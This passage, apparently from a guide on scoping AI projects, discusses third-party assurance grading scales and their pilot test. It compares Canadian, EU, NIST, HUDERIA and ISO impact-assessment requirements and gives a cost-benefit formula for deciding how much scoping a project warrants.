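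*Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 review by some of the same researchers, which found that about two-thirds of responsible-AI tools came without even suggestive evidence that they were usable or effective. Researchers can show fairly easily that a tool is usable, by watching people use it or asking them about it. To show that it is effective, they would have to assign projects at random to use the tool or not, then follow them long enough to see which systems turned out better. Kim and colleagues describe such a study but considered it beyond the scope of their work.

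An assessor should therefore give no credit for a completed checklist by itself. A checklist is useful for the discussion it prompts, and if that discussion mattered, the register should contain some record of it.

### Third-party assurance

Teams have a reason to judge their own records leniently. Kim and colleagues propose that outside professionals assess AI systems repeatedly, from the first idea to monitoring after launch. They call this *assurance*, a term from accounting, because the assessor examines both how people made the system and how it performs, and recommends improvements.

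The assessor first identifies the project's leaders, designers, developers, deployers, users and affected people. The next steps are to interview them and collect the data, code and documents. The assessor then grades each topic twice, once for the process and once for its outcome, and writes a report. Three of the process scales apply directly to scoping:

| Level | Turning the goal into a technical problem | Alternatives | Documentation |
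|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Lagging | The team gave no deliberate thought to different ways of doing it. | It considered neither the existing approach nor simpler options without AI. | It left no accessible record. |
| 2. Basic | It considered a few ways, in little depth. | It used the existing approach as a baseline. | It recorded some of the process. |
| 3. Intermediate | It considered enough ways in some depth, but did too little early work to understand their implications. | It also considered some simple options without AI, in little depth. | It recorded most of the process. |
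| 4. Industry-leading | It considered enough ways in great depth, and did early work on their implications before choosing. | It considered enough options without AI, in great depth. | It recorded all of the process. |

CarCorp, the car-finance company, would probably reach level 2 for its technical problem, since it considered two formulations but nobody worked out what each would mean for borrowers. The hospital might reach level 4, since it tested several definitions of decline and estimated the cost of a night nurse. But the scales do not define how many options are "sufficient", so two assessors could easily disagree over whether to give a 3 or a 4. The outcome scale for stakeholder engagement also needs correcting before anyone uses it, because an apparent slip in the wording gives the top grade to projects that have *not* incorporated stakeholders' input.

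Two of the researchers tried the framework on real systems. One system tagged business documents at a large private firm, which had already abandoned it. The other was meant to help a public agency allocate housing assistance and was still in testing. The researchers interviewed four people about the first and seven about the second, for one to two hours each.

Leaders at the firm had pushed for the tagging tool to show they were doing something with AI, although there was little evidence that the tool was feasible. A designer described the result as "building something that no one was asking for". On the housing project, three teams had worked on the model in turn, and one of its users struggled to answer questions about work done long before. Kim and colleagues conclude that if an organisation can't afford assurance at every stage, an early assessment may be the most valuable. The housing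 project also supports keeping dated entries, because interviews are a poor way to recover old decisions.

These results come from only a first test. The researchers had designed the scales using their interviews about the tagging tool, so it is unsurprising that using them would reveal problems with that tool. They did not collect either system's data, performance results or documentation, which left the outcome grades largely untested. They also interviewed nobody who needed housing, and one agency staff member doubted that such people would understand the questions.

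Six outside experts saw a ten-minute presentation of the framework and mostly thought it sound and usable. But one could not "fathom" any organisation they had worked with agreeing to third-party assurance. Another reason to want an independent trial is that PwC, an accounting firm that sells assurance services, sponsored a centre that helped fund the research.

### What laws and standards ask for

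If few organisations will volunteer for outside checks, much depends on what the law requires. Canada was early to require an assessment of automated systems. Federal departments must complete the *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, a questionnaire with 65 questions about risk and 41 about mitigation that together determine a system's impact level. The directive requiring it took effect in April 2019, according to the World Privacy Forum's *AI Governance on the Ground* (2024). Departments also have to explain why they want to automate, which trade-offs they considered, and whether they looked at a process without automation. This gives them a place to state value judgements, though most of the questions are about risk.

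The Canadian form records whether a project is in its design or implementation phase, which helps an assessor check when the assessment was done. One published example, Employment and Social Development Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results*, covers a machine-learning project to reduce the work of recalculating unemployment benefits and lists the phase as "Implementation". The department may well have completed an earlier assessment, and an assessor should ask to see it.

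*Article 27* of the EU AI Act will require some *deployers*, the organisations that use an AI system, to assess the system's impact on fundamental rights before its first use. The requirement covers public bodies, private providers of public services, and companies that use AI for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance. They will have to describe how and how often they will use the system, whom it is likely to affect, the risks to those people, the human oversight, and what they will do if harm occurs. They will also have to notify the authorities of the results and update the information when it changes.

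That list doesn't require a deployer to state values, assumptions or rejected alternatives. A deployer that buys a finished product could also complete the whole assessment after the developer has fixed the design. The duty applies only to systems for uses the Act lists as high-risk, such as deciding who gets welfare benefits. It may not cover the hospital's program if the law treats that program as a medical device.

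No deployer has this duty yet. The rules for high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses. Systems already in use by then will be exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. ECNL, a European non-profit, welcomed the survival of the rights assessment in its *AI Omnibus* (2026), since some companies had wanted to abolish it, but warned that developers may rush systems to market before the new date.

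Three other instruments are voluntary. The US standards agency NIST published its AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023. Under its "Map" function, an organisation documents a system's purpose and setting, and its own assumptions about the system's uses and risks. It should then know enough to make an initial decision on whether to go ahead. HUDERIA, adopted by a Council of Europe committee in November 2024, is a method for assessing risks to human rights, democracy and the rule of law. In one step, team members reflect on how their own backgrounds and social positions may shape their views. ISO/IEC 42005, an international standard from May 2025, gives guidance on assessing an AI system's impact on people and society.

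| Instrument | Status | Since | Values and assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canada's assessment | Mandatory for federal departments | April 2019 | Reasons, trade-offs and alternatives, but mostly risks |
| NIST's Map function | Voluntary | January 2023 | Assumptions about purposes, uses and risks |
| HUDERIA | Voluntary | November 2024 | The team's positionality, alongside risks to rights |
| ISO/IEC 42005 | Voluntary | May 2025 | Mainly uses, benefits and harms |
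| EU AI Act, Article 27 | Mandatory for some deployers | From December 2027 | Risks only |

The instrument that most clearly calls for written assumptions is voluntary, and the binding ones focus on risks. A team can list risks without questioning the project's goal, but it can fill this gap by attaching its register of assumptions to whichever form the law requires.

### The cost of time and delay

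Scoping takes time that a company may feel it doesn't have. A software engineer in the checklist study said, "I get paid to go fast", and pointed out that competitors released something every week. The interviews themselves take little time. For the housing project, seven people gave 7 to 14 hours in total, not counting the researchers' time. Delay can do serious harm, because if the hospital's program works, some patients will decline unnoticed in every month the team spends discussing it.

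A rough calculation shows when scoping is worth the cost. Let c be the cost of scoping, and L the loss it prevents when it catches a bad project. Let p be the probability that it does so, and D the cost of delaying a project that goes ahead. Scoping pays for itself when

pL > c + (1 − p)D,

which rearranges to

p > (c + D) / (L + D).

Amsterdam spent about €535,000 on Smart Check, and this example uses that amount as L. If scoping costs €40,000 (an invented figure) and delay costs nothing, scoping pays off if it catches more than about 7.5 per cent of projects. If delay costs €100,000, that threshold rises to 22 per cent.

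Nobody has measured p, so a team has to estimate it. The calculation leaves out harm to people, such as applicants whose benefits arrive late because of a needless investigation, and including it would strengthen the case for scoping. It also leaves out the chance that scoping will stop a good project, which would weaken the case.

The effort should therefore depend on how much harm a system could do and how hard that harm would be to reverse. A program that predicts how many meals the hospital's canteen will sell may need an hour and a page of entries. Several weeks are easier to justify for the overnight alerts.
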